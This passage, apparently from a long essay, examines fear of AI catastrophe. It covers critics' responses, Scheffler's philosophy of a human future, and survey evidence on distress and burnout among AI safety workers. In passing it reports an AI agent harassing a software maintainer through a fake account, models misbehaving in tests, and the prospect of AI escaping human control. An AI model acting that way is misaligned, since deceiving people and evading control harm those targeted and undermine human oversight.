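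In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect magazine that October, Philip Ball is more interested in why people believe the warnings. He finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher set off a panic by repeating what Nick Bostrom and others had been saying for years. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter gasped. Ball thinks the industry has trained the public to react like this by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. He would rather dispute the framing than the percentages, and he wants people to ask what makes the builders of a technology experts on the fate of humanity.

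In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that are already happening. Her argument doesn't require the belief in catastrophe to be false. She looks at how the warnings benefit Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, whatever they really think. All three called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

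These three pieces offer different kinds of relief. Bender and colleagues tell an anxious person that the threat isn't real, and give her company and some jokes. Ball gives her a reason to stop deferring to frightening experts. Lennard gives her other things to be angry about, including pollution from data centres, AI weapons and the enormous wealth of the people in charge. The reading list has a similar focus, with books on tech-worker organising and on how to resist.

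Lennard's case does not fully explain who believes in catastrophe and why. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign to ban superintelligence, so they can hardly think it is inevitable. Coxon left before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the panic, which would be unexpected if the panic were a successful advertisement. Convenience explains what chief executives say better than it explains what a resigning researcher says.

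The claim about evidence was stronger when AI could do less. It is no longer plausible that the technology is feeble. Whether it will escape human control is a separate question, and the evidence on that is still indirect. It consists of misbehaviour in tests and reasoning about systems that nobody has built, which could be called thin but does count as evidence. One of the articles that Bender and colleagues recommend, by Eryk Salvaggio, disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". Objecting to language that gives software a will of its own is reasonable. But in Christiano's example, an AI agent pestered a maintainer through a fake account, and the maintainer had the same problem whatever anyone calls it.

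Ball's argument is stronger, because people can know how to train a model without knowing how governments will respond to it, and Hinton himself admits that nobody can estimate the risk sensibly. Someone who has been lying awake because a man on television put the risk at 10% can fairly conclude that she needn't adopt that estimate.

### Existential mood

If Coxon said nothing new, it is strange that his posts frightened so many people. The concept of an *existential mood* may help explain why they did. Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, defines it in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) as a public mood that arises from what people take for granted about human extinction, including whether it is possible, how probable it is, whether it is becoming more probable, and whether it could happen soon.

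Torres argues that for most of Western history, nearly everyone assumed humanity was indestructible. Xenophanes thought that all humans would vanish at some point but would come back. Christians expected the world to end and humanity to live on with God. Extinction became thinkable only in the nineteenth century, when Byron imagined an empty Earth and Mary Shelley wrote *The Last Man*. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and realized that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. By 1903 Bertrand Russell was lamenting that all the achievements of human genius would perish with the solar system.

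If this idea applies to September 2026, Coxon changed people's assumptions more than he gave them an argument. Many people had vaguely supposed that AI might be dangerous one day. They began to assume the danger was close when he said, having just quit a leading company, that his colleagues expected it within years. People can absorb that assumption from headlines and conversations without having examined any argument or had an unhappy infancy, so the idea covers people whom Valentine's theory leaves out.

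Torres does not find the mood groundless. Bender and colleagues recommend Torres's work on the ideologies behind AI doomerism, but Torres thinks the global predicament has only worsened since about 2017 and that the decline seems to be accelerating. The title quotes a political scientist who, when asked in about that year how he was, said that every day felt like a funeral. He was talking about the state of the world in general, years before most people had heard of a chatbot, and neither his answer nor Torres's remark is an estimate of p(doom).

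Russell's gloom also shows that a person's mood can be a poor match for the danger. The catastrophe he mourned was unimaginably far in the future. Physicists still expect the Earth to become uninhabitable, but hardly anybody now dreads it.

### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true

Several commenters accused Valentine of *Bulverism*, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining what led them to the mistake. One pointed out that whether Hinton's mother held him as a baby has no bearing on whether it is dangerous to build a superintelligence nobody can control.

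The origin of a belief does affect how much other people should rely on it. Suppose a woman would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if she knew nothing about what AI researchers thought. She learns that many of them are alarmed, assumes that such alarm is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and raises her estimate to 25%. Then Valentine convinces her that these people would have been just as alarmed in either case. She should go back to 10% but no lower, because losing evidence for catastrophe doesn't give her evidence against it. She can still examine the arguments for herself.

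The same reasoning applies to Lennard's point about convenience, since a warning can suit a company and also be accurate. It also applies when believers dismiss calm people as being in denial. Valentine accepts most of this. In the replies to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he guessed that the doom was "exaggerated but not fabricated", and he worried that the exaggeration distorts what people do about the real problem. If he is right, correcting for the exaggeration may change less than he hopes, because someone who cuts their estimate from 20% to 10% after allowing for fear still has good reason to work on the danger.

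### Relief that does not depend on the odds

Reassurance that depends on AI being harmless is fragile even for people who accept it. A father who sleeps well because he has read that AI is mostly hype must avoid the news or explain it away each time a new system does something remarkable. If he changes his mind, he loses the relief at once, and if he is wrong, it won't have protected him or his children. One commenter recalled being told, early in the Covid pandemic, to stay healthy by not thinking about the virus. The advice to be less frightened was good, but people still needed to take precautions.

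The causes that the critics recommend are easier to defend than their reassurance. Opposing a polluting data centre, or organising the workers at an AI company, is worth doing whether p(doom) is 0% or 95%. It can also succeed within a year or two, which makes it useful to someone who feels that their efforts are too small to matter. It might also slow AI development, so a doomer and a critic could support the same campaign while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

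People can also believe catastrophe is likely without feeling dread. Two readers of *Here's the exit* said that their inner lives were nothing like Valentine's description, but that they still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. A commenter in 2025 found catastrophe before 2030 quite plausible and mostly felt like relaxing, except when an OpenAI announcement made them check whether they had been too optimistic. Another expected AI to end up making all the important decisions and was resigned to it. Conversely, a commenter with a lifelong anxiety disorder wasn't much worried about AI. These are a few people describing themselves on a forum, so we can't tell from them how common each case is.

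Getting from one state to the other can take a long time. One commenter needed about a decade to get over learning that humanity might not survive, and the guilt of not having done enough about it, but reported being happier and more productive afterwards. Sometimes a small thing helps. At a retreat in about 2015, Valentine was explaining to a facilitator how humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't follow all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and asked if he could hug him. Valentine didn't think it would matter but said yes, and started to cry. He felt better afterwards, though he had no new ideas about how to save the world.

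## Whether a meaningful life needs a human future

A person can lose her dread and still wonder whether her work is worth doing if nobody will be alive to use it. Lewis would have told her to carry on, and Sabien thinks good years count even though they end. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the most careful reasons for doubting them. In his Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife* (2012), he argues that much of what people care about would matter less to them, or stop mattering, if they knew humanity was about to end. His book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) builds on the lectures and includes replies by four other philosophers. By "the afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He addresses people who, like him, don't expect to survive death, so his argument applies only partly to a Christian such as Lewis.

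### An asteroid and an end to births

In Scheffler's *doomsday scenario*, you live to a normal age but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects that most people would be dismayed. He thinks few would dismiss the news because they wouldn't be there to see it, or stop to weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the torture and cruelty it would also end. He also expects that many of people's projects would come to matter less to them. They would see weaker reasons to pursue the projects, feel less when they went well or badly, and begin to doubt that they had ever been worthwhile.

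The asteroid also kills everyone you love who is still alive, and that might account for all of the dismay. Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. In this *infertility scenario* nobody dies early. The only people missing are those who will never be conceived, and nobody can say who they would have been. If the prospect still appals people, the reason can't be fear that their loved ones will die early. James imagined apathy so general that the British government opened pornography shops to keep up interest in sex. Scheffler finds widespread despair in such a world plausible, though he does not treat the novel as proof.

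Even this scenario doesn't fully isolate the loss of successors. The youngest people would grow old with nobody to nurse them or grow their food, which gives them a selfish reason for alarm. Scheffler replies that even if robots could look after them, people would still see the situation as a catastrophe. But robots wouldn't help couples who wanted children, and those couples surely account for some of the misery in James's world.

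Scheffler also thinks people would take these feelings to be right. Suppose a powerful being offered either to give humanity its future back or to hand out a drug that made everyone falsely believe it had one. Both would restore people's enthusiasm, but hardly anyone would think them equally good. This suggests people think the value of what they do depends on humanity actually having a future, not just on their believing it does. Scheffler allows that they could be mistaken, and most of his critics think they would be, at least in part.

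### Which activities need successors

Cancer research depends on people who come after us more clearly than almost anything else. A cure may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people for only a short time if humanity were about to end. The same goes for making cities safer in earthquakes and for work meant to keep a tradition alive. Hardly anyone disputes these cases. Yet researchers happily work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, so the project depends on humanity's survival rather than their own.

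Scholarship is a harder case. Scheffler imagines a historian planning research on Bulgarian military history who learns that no more children will be born and no longer sees the point of the research. He sees some appeal in saying that she is wrong, since the truth about Bulgaria's wars is as interesting as before. He is also tempted to say she has discovered that her work was worth doing largely as part of a conversation that would go on without her.

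Scheffler thinks few people would want to conceive a child who would die within a month of their own death. But a child who already exists still needs breakfast and someone to read to her, whether or not she will ever have grandchildren.

Scheffler makes exceptions for friendship and relief from severe pain. He thinks friends might matter even more to people facing the end together, though he adds that friendships draw on outside interests and might suffer if people lost those interests. Whether making music requires future generations depends on what the musician is doing. A composer who hopes orchestras will play her symphony in a hundred years needs them, but four friends playing a quartet for an evening don't obviously need them.

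Scheffler's most disputed example is a good meal. He suggests that people understand a human life as part of a chain of generations, and that without the chain they couldn't be sure what even eating well would mean to them. He offers this as a possibility, and his main argument doesn't need it. It seems the weakest part of the lectures, because people can stop enjoying meals, as they may when depressed, without the meals becoming any less worth enjoying.

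Scheffler's remarks on games bear on Lewis's darts players. The rules of a game create their own purposes, so learning that humanity will go extinct doesn't make putting a hotel on a Monopoly square any more pointless. But games are also a holiday from things that really matter, and Scheffler says people might not want the holiday if nothing else mattered. Darts may therefore be a good way to spend an occasional evening under the threat of the bomb, but not every evening.

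### Whether unborn strangers matter more to us than we do

Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and people don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertility scenario, the same people die at the same ages but nobody replaces them, and this looks like a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that in some respects it matters more to us that people we don't know come into existence than that we and those we love survive. He mostly means that we depend more on their existence than on our own survival. People who know they will die still plant trees and write books, but he thinks far fewer would if they knew humanity was about to disappear.

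Two of the philosophers who replied in the book, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, doubted that this shows unselfishness. As the philosopher Mark Johnston explains in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, they pointed out that if I need future people to stay motivated, my reason for wanting them to exist is partly about me. That reason might also extend only a few generations ahead. Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" matters little, and that the dependence would be remarkable whatever one called it.

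A better objection is that the comparison itself is unfair. People have always known that they will die, and they choose their projects accordingly, often by joining work that others can finish. Far fewer have chosen projects expecting humanity to end soon. Roman Altshuler argues in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* that a fair test would involve immortals who suddenly learn that they will die. An immortal who had set out to record the extinction of every star would probably be as devastated as James's characters. Scheffler had considered whether shock explains the difference, and replied that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would never have gained confidence in their activities. He may be right, but neither he nor Altshuler can test this.

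Johnston adds that people don't necessarily care more about a thing than about what depends on it. Everything anyone values depends on the Big Bang, but nobody loves the Big Bang more than their children. Scheffler partly anticipated this. He says that a lack of some mineral might also make a person's projects feel pointless, but it would only cause the feeling, whereas the end of humanity would seem to be a reason for it. To compare concern for loved ones with concern for humanity's future, Johnston imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that bombs will destroy in an hour. You can free them to live out their lives, but only if a device wipes out humanity after they have all died. He thinks the test still needs adjusting because future people so greatly outnumber one's friends, and he doesn't know what he would choose in a fair version.

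So these objections weaken the ranking more than the dependence. A mother who fears AI mainly because of what it might do to her daughter is not mistaken about what matters to her.

### Whether people would be right to lose heart

Wolf thought Scheffler's gloomy prediction might come true for a while. But according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she argued that people should then "snap out of it", because they could still make beautiful things, learn and help each other. Her example, like Scheffler's, was Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who gives up homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Everyone agrees that Alvy should do his homework if the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thought Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own natural death. Wolf saw no good reason for treating the two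 cases differently, since there would still be plenty of time for the homework to be useful.

Scheffler isn't sure there is a reason. He suspects that people can't fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters. That explains why a distant end doesn't upset them, but it doesn't show that a nearer end should. Wolf's argument seems stronger on this point.

Frankfurt replied that whatever people value for its own sake would keep its value without a human future. He thought a painter could find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous picture even if nobody would be alive to see it a month after her death. Altshuler answers that someone can still believe painting is valuable and not feel like doing it, because good work is hard and most artists want an audience. He imagines Frankfurt alone with a quill on an island that will sink after his death, and doubts that he would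 have written his reply to Scheffler there. This is a fair point about motivation, but Frankfurt would have no living or future readers on the island, while an artist in an infertile world would still have several billion people to paint for.

Johnston's objection is more general. Suppose a life can have value only if valuable lives come after it. The last generation has no successors, so their lives would lack value, and so would their parents' lives, and so on back to the first humans. Since humanity will end sometime, nobody's life would ever have had value. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays each investor out of the next one's money. He says we should hope that value doesn't depend on later lives in this way, and he thinks ordinary joy shows that it doesn't. The pleasure of talking with friends or listening to a story is what he calls self-standing, because it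 needs no later generation to justify it.

Scheffler is not committed to this extreme conclusion, because he says only that *many* activities would lose their value, and he exempts friendship. The last people could therefore still have lives worth something, and the loss of value would not pass back through earlier generations. But his argument then supports a more modest conclusion than he sometimes states, as when he says that the very idea of things mattering needs a human future.

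In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman tests the disputed middle ground with the example of an ice sculptor. Alice is carving a piece for a single evening's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it afterwards. Halfway through, she learns that no more children will be born. The same guests will still enjoy the same sculpture as much as she had planned, so Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value it less. A defender of Scheffler could say that she was also carrying on the tradition of sculpture, which will now die out. The loss of that tradition might make her sad, but it is hard to see how it makes the evening worse for anybody.

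Timmerman also argues that the end of births need not make most people's lives worse overall. Most jobs already serve people who are alive now. A cancer researcher whose project had lost its point could fight poverty instead, and he thinks she might save hundreds of children who would otherwise have died. He claims only that people could and should switch, not that they would. He thinks it would still be right to lament that the world will contain far less good than anyone had expected, and that a man who had arranged his life around becoming a father would have lost something central to who he is, even if he lived just as well in another way.

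That argument rests on the assumptions that society will keep working and that most people have many years left. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within three years rejects the second, and retraining for a new career may take most of the time they expect to have left.

### Evidence about how people would react

Scheffler's prediction rests mainly on introspection. In a short version of the argument on an NYU Law website, he appeals to his own reaction and those of most people he has discussed it with. It is doubtful that these people are representative, since they presumably chose to discuss the end of the world with a philosopher.

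Surveys have asked a related question, whether human extinction would be bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans thought so. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction within the next 100 years. In each sample, 66% to 70% of participants said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good.

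The people in the middle don't seem to fit Scheffler's "we", although he never claimed to speak for everybody. They may not have imagined the prospect vividly, or they may not care much about what happens after they and their families are gone. Either way, these surveys measured moral judgements, and someone can think extinction would be terrible and still expect to enjoy a quartet the evening before it. A direct test would need to track people's interest in their work, friends and hobbies as they came to believe that humanity was about to end, and no one seems to have done that.

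The people already described are a small and unrepresentative substitute. Soares stopped saving for retirement but kept campaigning and still recommends picnics. He seems to have lost interest in one kind of project, as everyone in this debate would predict, rather than fallen into the general apathy of James's novel. But he thinks catastrophe is likely, not certain, which may be why he keeps going.

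### When catastrophe is probable

Scheffler stipulates in his cases that the end is certain. At the start of his lectures, he says he is aware that human life could end suddenly at any time but normally takes its continuation for granted. So the confidence he has in mind is compatible with some risk, though he doesn't say how much.

A p(doom) of 50% makes the value of a single project that needs successors uncertain rather than halving it. If Scheffler is correct about scholarship, the historian's book will have its full value if humanity survives and rather little if it doesn't. She therefore has an even chance of having written something worthwhile, and people build good careers on worse chances than that. Plenty of cancer researchers, for example, spend decades on an idea that turns out to be wrong.

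The average value of work for the future does shrink in proportion to the chance of survival, and this matters when choosing between projects. Suppose a doctor can either treat patients for the next few years or look for a cure. Treating patients will do 100 units of good even if a catastrophe follows. The research will do 300 units on average if humanity survives and none if it doesn't. With a p(doom) of 10%, the research is worth 270 units, so she should do it. At 50% it is worth 150, which is still better than treating patients. At 95% it is worth 15, and she should see patients. The switch comes when p(doom) passes two-thirds, although the value of the research falls steadily throughout. If the cure were ten times as valuable, she should continue the research until p(doom) reached about 97%. There is therefore no general threshold beyond which work for the future becomes pointless, and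 a person who feels that there is one should check which alternative she is comparing it with.

People's feelings may not follow this arithmetic. As Pettit pointed out in his account of hope, poor odds can discourage people more than they should. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may treat each piece of bad news as settling the matter, and lose interest in a book that still has an even chance of finding readers. If Scheffler is right about how much people rely on confidence in the future, they could lose interest in this way well before the odds justify it.

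Shared projects can also collapse because people doubt that they will continue. Scheffler describes traditions as the work of many generations, each of which has to take it up from the last. Suppose a dictionary needs four editors in succession. If each is 80% likely to carry on, the dictionary has a 41% chance of being finished. If worry about AI lowers each editor's likelihood to 50%, the chance of finishing falls to about 6%, even if the catastrophe never comes. An editor who keeps working therefore protects the project partly by making it easier for others to believe that it will continue.

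A meal with friends, the ice sculpture and an afternoon spent nursing someone are worth just as much whether p(doom) is 10%, 50% or 95%. But someone with a high p(doom) should expect fewer such afternoons, because the catastrophe would probably kill her too, whereas in both of Scheffler's scenarios she lives out her life. For someone whose days consist mostly of things like these, early death is a much bigger part of the threat from AI than the absence of successors.

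One of Timmerman's consolations also depends on extinction being certain. If humanity were sure to end, he observes, people could enjoy the resources they would otherwise save for later generations. At a p(doom) of 50%, those generations have an even chance of existing and needing the resources, so nobody is entitled to use them up.

Religious people have long lived with the belief that the world will end at an unknown date. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Scheffler and his critics for drawing on films and novels while ignoring this tradition, although much biblical teaching assumes that the end may be close and treats compassion as all the more binding. It helped that most of these believers trusted God to outlast the world, but they still married, farmed, and built cathedrals that took longer than a lifetime to finish.

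### If people survive but lose control

AI catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but have no say in what happens. Johnston thinks Scheffler's worry would still arise in such futures, although on a simple reading it wouldn't, because we would have successors. He says he would be at least as demoralised by a human future without worthwhile lives as by no future at all, and one of his examples is humans kept as docile food for aliens. Much would depend on how people lived under AI control. If people were well looked after, a string quartet could still play to an audience that loved the music, but a reformer who had given her life to democracy would have lost what she worked for.

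AI systems might themselves count as successors. In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether it would help if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared as humans died out. He thinks they might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that they would seem as good as human descendants. AI systems that had learned from human writing would at least have a close historical connection to us. That connection would be little comfort if they had killed us and cared nothing for what we had written, and nobody knows whether they would be persons.

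### Whether preventing the catastrophe escapes the problem

A high p(doom) affects the value of cancer research and AI safety research differently. A cancer researcher relies on others to ensure that humanity survives to use her cure, so the cure's expected value is proportional to the chance of survival. A safety researcher works on survival itself, so the value of her work depends on how much she can raise that chance. The same small improvement in the log odds raises the chance of survival most when that chance is around 50%.

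| p(doom) | Average value left in a project that needs survivors | What a small push to the log odds adds, compared with its effect at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 19% |

As p(doom) rises from 10% to 95%, the average value of the cancer research falls by a factor of 18, while that of the safety research roughly halves. If catastrophe were certain, she could at most delay it, and if she tries to prevent it and fails, she will not have done what she set out to do. Scheffler's argument doesn't settle whether the attempt would still have been worth making, a question that Yudkowsky, Sabien and van der Lugt answer in their own ways.

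He does explain why she would go on caring. Humanity's survival is another of his exceptions, since it would matter to people even if they had no confidence in it. In the lectures he calls it good fortune that people can do something about humanity's survival, when they can do nothing to survive their own deaths. *Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler, 2018) develops this into four kinds of reason, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists in a review as interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. People have an interest in humanity's survival because their own projects depend on it. They may love humanity. Valuing anything, such as music, normally includes wanting it to last. And future people depend on us for their existence, while we depend on them for much of our sense of purpose. None of these reasons requires a sense of duty or a calculation of total happiness.

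Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that humanity's end would matter to the meaning of people's lives because they are attached to humanity, rather than because they contribute to its future. This applies even to people who can't affect the odds of catastrophe. A cellist who can do nothing about AI may be as attached to humanity as any researcher. On this view, she has as much reason to grieve for it and to be glad that it exists now.

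A person who works only on survival faces a different difficulty, because survival is valuable largely for what people do with it. Henry, the researcher who swore off dating to concentrate on AI safety, is trying to protect for others something he no longer seeks for himself. He may think a few years' sacrifice is worth it, and if the odds of catastrophe are even, the sacrifice may do more good now than at any other time. But Johnston's self-standing joys don't have to wait until the danger is over, and if Henry's estimate of 50% is right, he has an even chance of missing them by waiting.

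## Despair and burnout among people who expect catastrophe: the evidence

Henry gave up dating to work on AI safety, and Valentine came close to suicide after years of terror about AI catastrophe. Such cases suggest that expecting catastrophe harms people, but people who work on AI safety also have long hours, short contracts and fierce competition for jobs, any of which could exhaust someone who thought AI was harmless. To find out whether the belief itself does harm, researchers would need to compare people who hold it with similar people who don't, preferably over several years. Nobody seems to have done this. The available evidence consists of individual reports, a few small surveys and some large polls.

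### Reports from workplaces and clinics

The most specific report is about Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several staff at the institute had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. According to Electronic Times, a Korean newspaper that summarised the story, four people familiar with the situation cited the intense testing before each new model's release and how fast the technology was spreading and improving.

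Taking leave is stronger evidence of harm than a gloomy forum comment. But most workplaces of any size have a few people off with stress, and we can't tell from "several" whether the institute's rate was unusually high. Deadline pressure and fear also tend to arrive together, because each more capable model gives the testers both a deadline and a new reason to be frightened. A tester who breaks down in the week of a release may not know which caused it.

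Reports from AI companies mostly describe fear. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Coxon told the BBC after resigning that people still working at Anthropic were "genuinely frightened". Some of his colleagues had looked at property in the countryside. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, who wrote that he could finally "feel the existential threat". Neither man was describing burnout, and people looking for a home in the countryside have not given up on the future. Coxon was also describing other people, and the frightened ones may have been the most likely to confide in him.

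Therapists have noticed the change as well. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI with clients, even those outside the technology industry. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread", which he says includes worry about lost opportunities as well as threats to humanity. Therapists can describe what troubles their clients, but they rarely meet people who expect catastrophe and feel fine, so their accounts don't show how common this distress is among people who expect catastrophe.

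The comments on Yudkowsky's dignity post, some of them distressed, include people who were coping, but they come only from readers who chose to write. A reaction on the day someone reads a bleak essay is also weak evidence of how they felt a year later.

The most serious reports are from 2021, when a former MIRI researcher described on LessWrong her psychotic episode in 2017 and other breakdowns among people close to MIRI and CFAR. She attributed them partly to secrecy and constant talk of how AI might destroy the world. Others who had been there disagreed, and some blamed psychedelic drugs and the influence of one small social circle. Hardly anyone denied that several people had become seriously ill. With so few cases and so many possible causes, nobody can tell whether fear of AI made them ill.

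### Surveys of people in the field

In a 2024 survey of 37 people pursuing AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand, two-thirds sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected, and 83% at least sometimes had negative emotions. Both figures are often quoted. The organiser, who said he was not a trained social scientist, first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each. He based the survey on those interviews, with 15 questions about career obstacles and two about mental health.

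Twenty of the 37 respondents did not yet work in AI safety but hoped to. The question about negative emotions gave low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure as examples, so someone who worried about job applications but never thought about extinction would have counted among the 83% who reported such emotions. Respondents rated a shortage of well-paid local jobs (3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5) and a lack of mentors (3.03) as the most severe obstacles. The survey is decent evidence that trying to enter a small field far from its main centres is lonely and discouraging, but it can't show that expecting catastrophe has the same effect.

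A more recent survey, which Spencer Greenberg described on a podcast in 2026, covered a wider range of problems. Its 80 participants worked on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. The median participant reported six problems, and 52% said their problems reduced their effectiveness at least moderately.

| Problem | Share of the 80 who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
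| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud who will be found out) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Burnout was about twice as common as hopelessness, the item closest to despair. Few participants appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. More typically, they could still do their jobs but struggled to rest, stay motivated and keep work out of their evenings. Fear of death was the least common item, perhaps partly because some participants work on chicken welfare and may not expect AI to kill them. Figures for the AI safety workers alone might be different.

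The 80 participants were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size could give a burnout figure about 11 percentage points too high or too low. People with problems may have been more eager to take part, or too busy or tired to do so, so it's unclear which way this skewed the figure.

Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for the effective altruism movement, surveyed that community in 2023 and again in early 2026. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of them have gone into AI safety. The 2026 survey was confidential, took about 15 minutes and was open to anyone in the movement. Rethink Wellbeing ran it to learn what holds back people's wellbeing and productivity, so that it could decide which programmes to build. The survey is well suited to that purpose but less suited to estimating how many effective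 altruists are unwell, because people interested in mental health are more likely to fill it in. Many effective altruists also work on global poverty or farm animals, so a high rate of distress in the movement would not show that AI in particular was the cause.

### Fear of catastrophe or an insecure job

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has described six clients, with details changed to protect them. Alex left a company working on ageing because he expected AI either to destroy humanity or to cure ageing, and he wondered whether he should still floss. Bella was anxious because nobody could tell her how much time was left, and her previous therapist had made the anxiety worse by treating her fear as irrational. Both would probably feel much better if they came to believe AI was safe.

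It is less clear that the others would. Dmitry, a student, worked on AI safety at all hours until he burned out, and then became depressed because he couldn't work. Ezra applied to several organisations, got rejected by all of them and took a job elsewhere that made him sad. Chang lived far from the field's main centres and had nobody to discuss it with in person. Francesca thought the arguments that AI is dangerous were sound, but kept doubting herself because respected scientists dismissed them. Graduate students in many subjects would recognise most of these problems.

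After the survey of 80 people appeared, one commenter compared its results with figures for people early in academic careers. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, while 45% of the 80 had considered cutting back or leaving. An analysis of nine studies, covering 15,626 PhD students in total, found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24%, while 29% of the 80 reported hopelessness or depression. In a study of 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often felt like imposters, compared with 60% of the 80.

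These comparisons are rough because the 29% and the 24% measure different things. A person can tick "hopelessness or depression" after a bad month without having the symptoms a clinical questionnaire screens for. The commenter's suggestion was still good. Many people in AI safety suffer for the same reasons as postdocs in chemistry, though they may prefer to think it is because their work is so important.

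Someone replied that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if AI safety workers are just as distressed, the subject itself may be causing some of their distress. This argument depends on jobs in AI safety being secure. Some are, especially at the large companies, but many newcomers move between fellowships that last from nine weeks to five months. One estimate put the number of full-time jobs at AI safety organisations in 2025 at about 1,100, and organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. Of 18 former participants it followed up with five months after their funding extension ended, 17% were unemployed.

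Insecurity, fear of catastrophe, or a combination of the two could account for much of the distress. A researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within five years and has just received her sixth rejection may feel that she is failing to protect her children as well as failing in her career. Believing that the work is important also makes people work harder, which helps the work but may harm them. If AI safety workers became convinced that the danger was small, some would sleep better, but some would lose their sense of purpose.

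A survey could separate these causes better than any has so far by asking people for their p(doom), their working hours and how long is left on their contract. If people with similar contracts and hours were more distressed the higher their p(doom), that would suggest the belief matters. The survey would need far more than 80 people, because with 80, a gap of 20 percentage points between the more worried half and the less worried half could easily be chance. Researchers would still have to check whether the estimate or the distress came first, since Valentine may be right that anxiety raises the estimate.

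### A questionnaire in which 96% feared death

Much higher figures come from outside the field. For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported that, in the context of rapid advances in AI, 96% of participants feared death, 93% had anxiety about meaninglessness and 88% felt guilt. These rates seem too high to attribute entirely to AI.

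The survey used an existing questionnaire about existential anxiety, based on the theologian Paul Tillich's account of it. People answer yes or no to each of its 13 statements. The only change was to put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before every statement, so a participant would read that phrase followed by, for example, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety."

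The opening phrase asks participants to think about AI, but the statement that follows is about death. A woman who has been afraid of dying since she was eight will probably answer yes, and she has no way to indicate that her fear has other causes. Most people fear death at least sometimes, so the figure would probably be high with any opening phrase. To find out what AI adds, Alkhalifah and colleagues could have given a random half of the participants the original questionnaire, which doesn't mention AI. If 90% of that half had also counted as fearing death, AI could be responsible for about six percentage points, and if 96% had, for none.

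Another of their results suggests that it would have been close to none. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were not aware of recent developments in AI, such as ChatGPT. Only 12 of the 300 did not count as fearing death. So even if all 12 were among the unaware, at least 131 people were counted as fearing death "in terms of" developments they were not aware of.

The method of counting raised the figure further. The questionnaire has two statements about death, the one above and another for people who are not anxious about dying because they are ready for it. Judging by the totals, anyone who gave the anxious answer to either statement was counted as fearing death. That would include a calm person who doesn't feel prepared for whatever death may bring. By calculation from the published numbers, 168 people, or 56%, gave the anxious answer to both.

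Some results also suggest that participants misunderstood the questions or that the data contain errors. Eighty-two percent answered no to "I know life has meaning", which is hard to believe of almost any group. With the added phrase in front, the sentence barely makes sense, and participants may have been answering some other question. The paper reports the share of participants with jobs as 64% in its text but 32% in a table. Participants were mostly young people who found an English-language form on social media. The study can be useful as a list of things that could worry people about AI, but its 96% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of people whom AI has made afraid to die.

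### How clinicians classify the fear

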